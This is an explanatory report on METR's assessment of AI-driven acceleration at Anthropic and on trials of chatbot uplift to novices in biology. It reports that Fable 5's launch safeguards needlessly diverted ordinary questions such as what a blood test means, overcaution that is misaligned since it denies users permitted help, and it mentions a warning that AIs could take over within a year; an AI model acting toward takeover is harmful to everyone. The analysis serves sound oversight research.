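For its November 2026 assessment, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then estimated how much of any acceleration came from AI.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

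Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had best informed them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't judge it themselves.

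The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

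Publicly released models alone would have given a less striking result. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an estimate published with one of Anthropic's models was about 1.7 times, and recent internal models raised it to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

### The earlier trend as a baseline

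To say that progress is 1.9 times as fast, METR has to assume that it would otherwise have continued at its earlier rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year. Under this assumption, the index would otherwise have risen by 10 points that year, and the acceleration added the other 9.

Like any before-and-after comparison, this is weak evidence. METR had little choice, because Anthropic can't repeat its research without AI and every serious competitor also uses AI.

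The earlier trend is an imperfect baseline. AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025, so the baseline includes some of the effect METR wanted to measure, which would make the acceleration look too small. But the company's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so if progress was faster than average during part of the baseline period, the ratio that matters for the policy is lower than 1.9. The comparison also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

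METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the index. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty within a single analysis. The low end would mean almost no acceleration, and the high end would put Anthropic well past its threshold.

One of the most informative checks included models from all developers and lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of its later progress was only catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first reason would mean that 1.9 is too high.

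Still, METR's method has a big advantage over counting code or asking staff, because it measures whether the models got better. If researchers use AI to write long code that nobody needs, that code doesn't raise the index.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models doesn't explain the result.

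If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's point about computing power concerns training, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas. Once AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments.

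Greenblatt's formula shows how much this could matter. If AI tripled labour and Anthropic also tripled the computing power for experiments, software progress would triple. With labour alone, it would rise by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. Labour therefore contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI.

AI could also be credited with the other part if Anthropic bought the extra computers only because faster researchers had more ideas to test, since it wouldn't have bought them without AI. But the policy's threshold depends on whether AI automation, rather than faster growth in computing power, explains the doubling, so Tadepalli's distinction is the relevant one.

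### What the evidence implies

Cotra draws a much stronger conclusion from METR's result. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software, so doubling overall progress requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better software depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of about ten times.

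This agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say their uplift is about twelvefold. Kwa's formula also gives 6.7 if we take the 45-fold rise in code at face value. But staff have reported implausible gains before, and the 45-fold figure has all the problems of the eightfold one. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it isn't evidence that AI did. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the labour uplift is much smaller.

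According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's result surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. A doubling without extra growth in computing power is evidence against the view that a shortage of computers would immediately cancel any gain in labour, though the shortage could still limit progress later. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which would already be hard to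 manage.

Responding to Anthropic's chart of how much research its staff delegate to Claude, Arvind Narayanan, a long-standing sceptic of rapid automation, argued that delegating tasks is different from making faster progress. He says software firms whose AI writes nearly all their code have shipped only moderately faster. He expects people to remain the bottleneck because they do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify.

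This objection is strong against Anthropic's output figures but weaker against METR's index, which doesn't depend on who did the work. Even so, benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks, which Narayanan expects AI to take over first, so a model could improve quickly on them while the less well-defined parts of research still needed people.

### The cost of being wrong

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a speedup above 2 seemed plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative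 than "less than two".

Anthropic did say it was less confident than before. Benzinga (2026) reports that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they could no longer register improvements in the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

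If Anthropic underestimates the speedup, its precautions arrive late. Suppose a safety team needs six months to build a reliable test for a dangerous ability. If models improve at twice the old pace, they gain abilities in those six months that used to take a year, and the test may be out of date when it is ready. The error would also be hard for outsiders to notice, because the company holds the data.

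The harm from overestimating the speedup depends on what Anthropic has to do in response. If it only has to publish a case about misalignment, a false alarm takes some staff time, may cause a delay, and makes the next warning a little less credible. Missing a real doubling would be much worse. An estimate of 1.9, when the true figure could plausibly be above or below 2, is therefore enough reason to publish the case now.

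Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. He thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. If Christiano is right, waiting for better evidence could be disastrous. If the speedup is closer to 1.1, a pause would delay useful technology, and a pause by Anthropic alone could let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

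The public evidence is compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling of research speed. The evidence that METR found most persuasive might narrow the range, but outsiders can't see it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators examine the full assessment without publishing the details the company wants to keep from its competitors.

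## Whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology more than the internet does

Anthropic's safety policy also has thresholds for models that could help people make weapons, and the company defines this risk partly by comparison with older tools. When it launched its strongest models in June 2026, Anthropic described the danger as help with causing serious harm that malicious people "couldn't have received from other sources", such as internet search engines. A chatbot that only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming.

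Testers usually measure what a chatbot adds by running a trial with novices. One group has the internet, the other has the internet and a chatbot, and both attempt the same tasks. Testers often switch off the chatbot's safeguards first, because otherwise a finding of no difference could mean either that the model had no useful information or that its refusals worked. A developer needs to know which before deciding what safeguards the model needs.

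The baseline in these trials usually excludes AI. In the largest one, the researchers blocked AI summaries on the control group's search pages, and in 2025 Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. These trials estimate how much language models help as a whole, which may be more than a new model adds to those already on sale. If every company instead used its rivals' models as the baseline, each could drop its safeguards by pointing to the others. Still, a single company could reasonably argue that releasing its model changes nothing if a rival's is just as helpful.

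### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, which the researchers chose because the skills it required could be misused.

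All the participants had four hours of training in using language models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask an expert, and the staff who marked the results didn't know which group each one came from. Earlier public trials of hands-on work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

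The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five people using only the internet did this, as did four people using both the internet and AI. The table compares these results with what people had expected.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
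| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes the ratios that the planners and forecasters expected. With only nine successes in total, the trial was too small to estimate the ratio precisely. The researchers calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these success rates would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

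The trial is much more informative about how many novices succeed at all. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 21 at the forecast rate of 27%. The effect of AI on the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about nine percentage points to a gain of about six, so the trial rules out the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected.

In the secondary results, people with AI did better on four of the five tasks taken separately. The clearest difference was on the easiest core task, which 68.8% of them completed, compared with 55.3% of the control group, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% versus 62.5%), and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. But a trial that tests several tasks will sometimes produce one significant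 result by chance.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the effect was positive. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Most likely, AI helped a little, mainly by getting people started and further along, and few novices could finish with or without it.

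Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), another comparison from the same month, found a large effect. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions and computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, as they had on medical questions.

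*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* was a smaller study than the laboratory trial. Ten people without science backgrounds took the written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computer tasks, typically one task each. The figure of 4.16 therefore depends heavily on how well a few people used a chatbot.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the results differed only partly because novices can copy a chatbot's answers but not practised manual skill. With colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, focusing on one core task that began with choices people could work out entirely on a computer.

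The trial's original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached that point as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used the right choices in their last attempt, and the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people went on to succeed, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory.

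Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but asking a newer model the old questions tests only its advice. Only another trial can show what novices do with that advice.

### What the trial cost and how fast it dated

Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's two senior authors, set out lessons from it in a February note for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Creating a good set of biology test questions for AI costs a similar amount, which Righetti puts at $0.4 million for one leading set and $2.9 million for another. Staff were harder to find than funding, since the trial needed the full attention of a team of four for more than a year.

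Companies usually release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The researchers added new releases from the three companies as they appeared, but one came out only four days before the trial ended. The results were published in February 2026, six months after the last session. By the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the models tested were more than a year old.

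Righetti doesn't think a trial for every model is feasible, and instead proposes running one about twice a year. The results would be used to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each new model are still informative. Testing several models in each trial would help, because most of the cost is fixed once researchers have recruited participants.

This plan only works for releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't add safeguards to those copies.

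Righetti also warns that a trial may underestimate what people could do with the same model later, once they learn to use it well or others build tools around it. For example, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. But in the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check, which is some evidence against this concern.

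### Claude Opus 4 and a risk Anthropic couldn't rule out

In May 2025, before any of this evidence existed, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold for these safeguards at the ability to significantly help people with basic science backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included separate AI models that read questions and answers and block a narrow range of harmful content, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

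Anthropic had run its own comparison, with groups of 8 to 10 people. Each participant had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic, the group with only the internet scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.53 times the internet-only score. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

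Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. This was sensible because the figures were imprecise. Anthropic gives both averages a margin of 13 points, so the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 times (76 ÷ 12). Both extremes are unlikely, but the range covers everything from almost no uplift to well beyond the upper limit.

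In the announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, but was applying them anyway to have them ready before it needed them and to start learning how to improve them. It said it might remove them if further tests placed the model below the threshold, and that they might occasionally block legitimate questions. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices in internal tests.

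Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial, which began about a month later. The intervals for the core tasks and the pooled estimate both end at 2.62, just below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The company had set that limit for written plans, and participants could choose among several models, so this isn't a clean test of Opus 4. Still, it suggests that the model was less dangerous in a novice's hands than Anthropic had feared, though the company could not have known that in May 2025.

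### Decisions on later models

By February 2026 Anthropic called biology a "zone of ambiguity". It said its models now passed most of the quick tests, so those tests couldn't show that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

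Since then, Anthropic has mostly assumed that its strongest models can help novices. In June it treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which covers novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, provided limited uplift. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

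Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

The debate has therefore moved from novices to experts, whom the laboratory trial didn't study. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success on novel research is difficult to define. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams with expert knowledge to write plans with the model's help, and relied partly on estimates of how they would have done without it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders thought reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16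 participants said they couldn't have done the work in 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 did.

These estimates rely on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without the model, not on a control group, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such guesses can be. But if the graders were off by the same factor of 1.5 as METR's programmers, the work would still have taken ten days without the model and two with it. A better reason to doubt the danger is that no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and an unworkable plan isn't much of a threat, even if it is produced quickly. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have crossed it.

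### False reassurance and needless restriction

The laboratory trial's finding of "no significant difference" could be falsely reassuring, because it rests on nine successes and on models that gave wrong advice their successors no longer give. A company that cited the trial to justify loosening its safeguards on a late-2026 model would be relying on evidence about older models. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, including obtaining materials, so it can't show how many people could complete the whole process, with or without AI.

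The opposite worry is that a company will restrict a useful tool because it scores well on tests that nobody has compared with an internet search. The experts and forecasters who predicted a 27% success rate in the laboratory made a similar mistake, and Righetti reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Restrictions also hinder people with ordinary questions. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with conservative safeguards that switched users to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut these switches by about 85% in its testing, with the biggest difference for questions such as what a blood test means. Anthropic evidently decided that most of the original switches weren't needed for safety.

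When a model stays on a company's own servers, needless restriction is easier to correct than too little restriction. Anthropic took about two months to relax Fable 5's safeguards, and affected users could still use a weaker model in the meantime. Righetti advises building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since they take months to develop. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 fits that advice, and the trial's later result doesn't make it a bad one.

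But a company could use the same reasoning to keep any restriction forever if it never runs the comparison that might show the restriction is unnecessary. Regular trials would guard against both this and false reassurance. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the company can't add safeguards, so a null result from an older model is a particularly poor reason to release a new model's weights.
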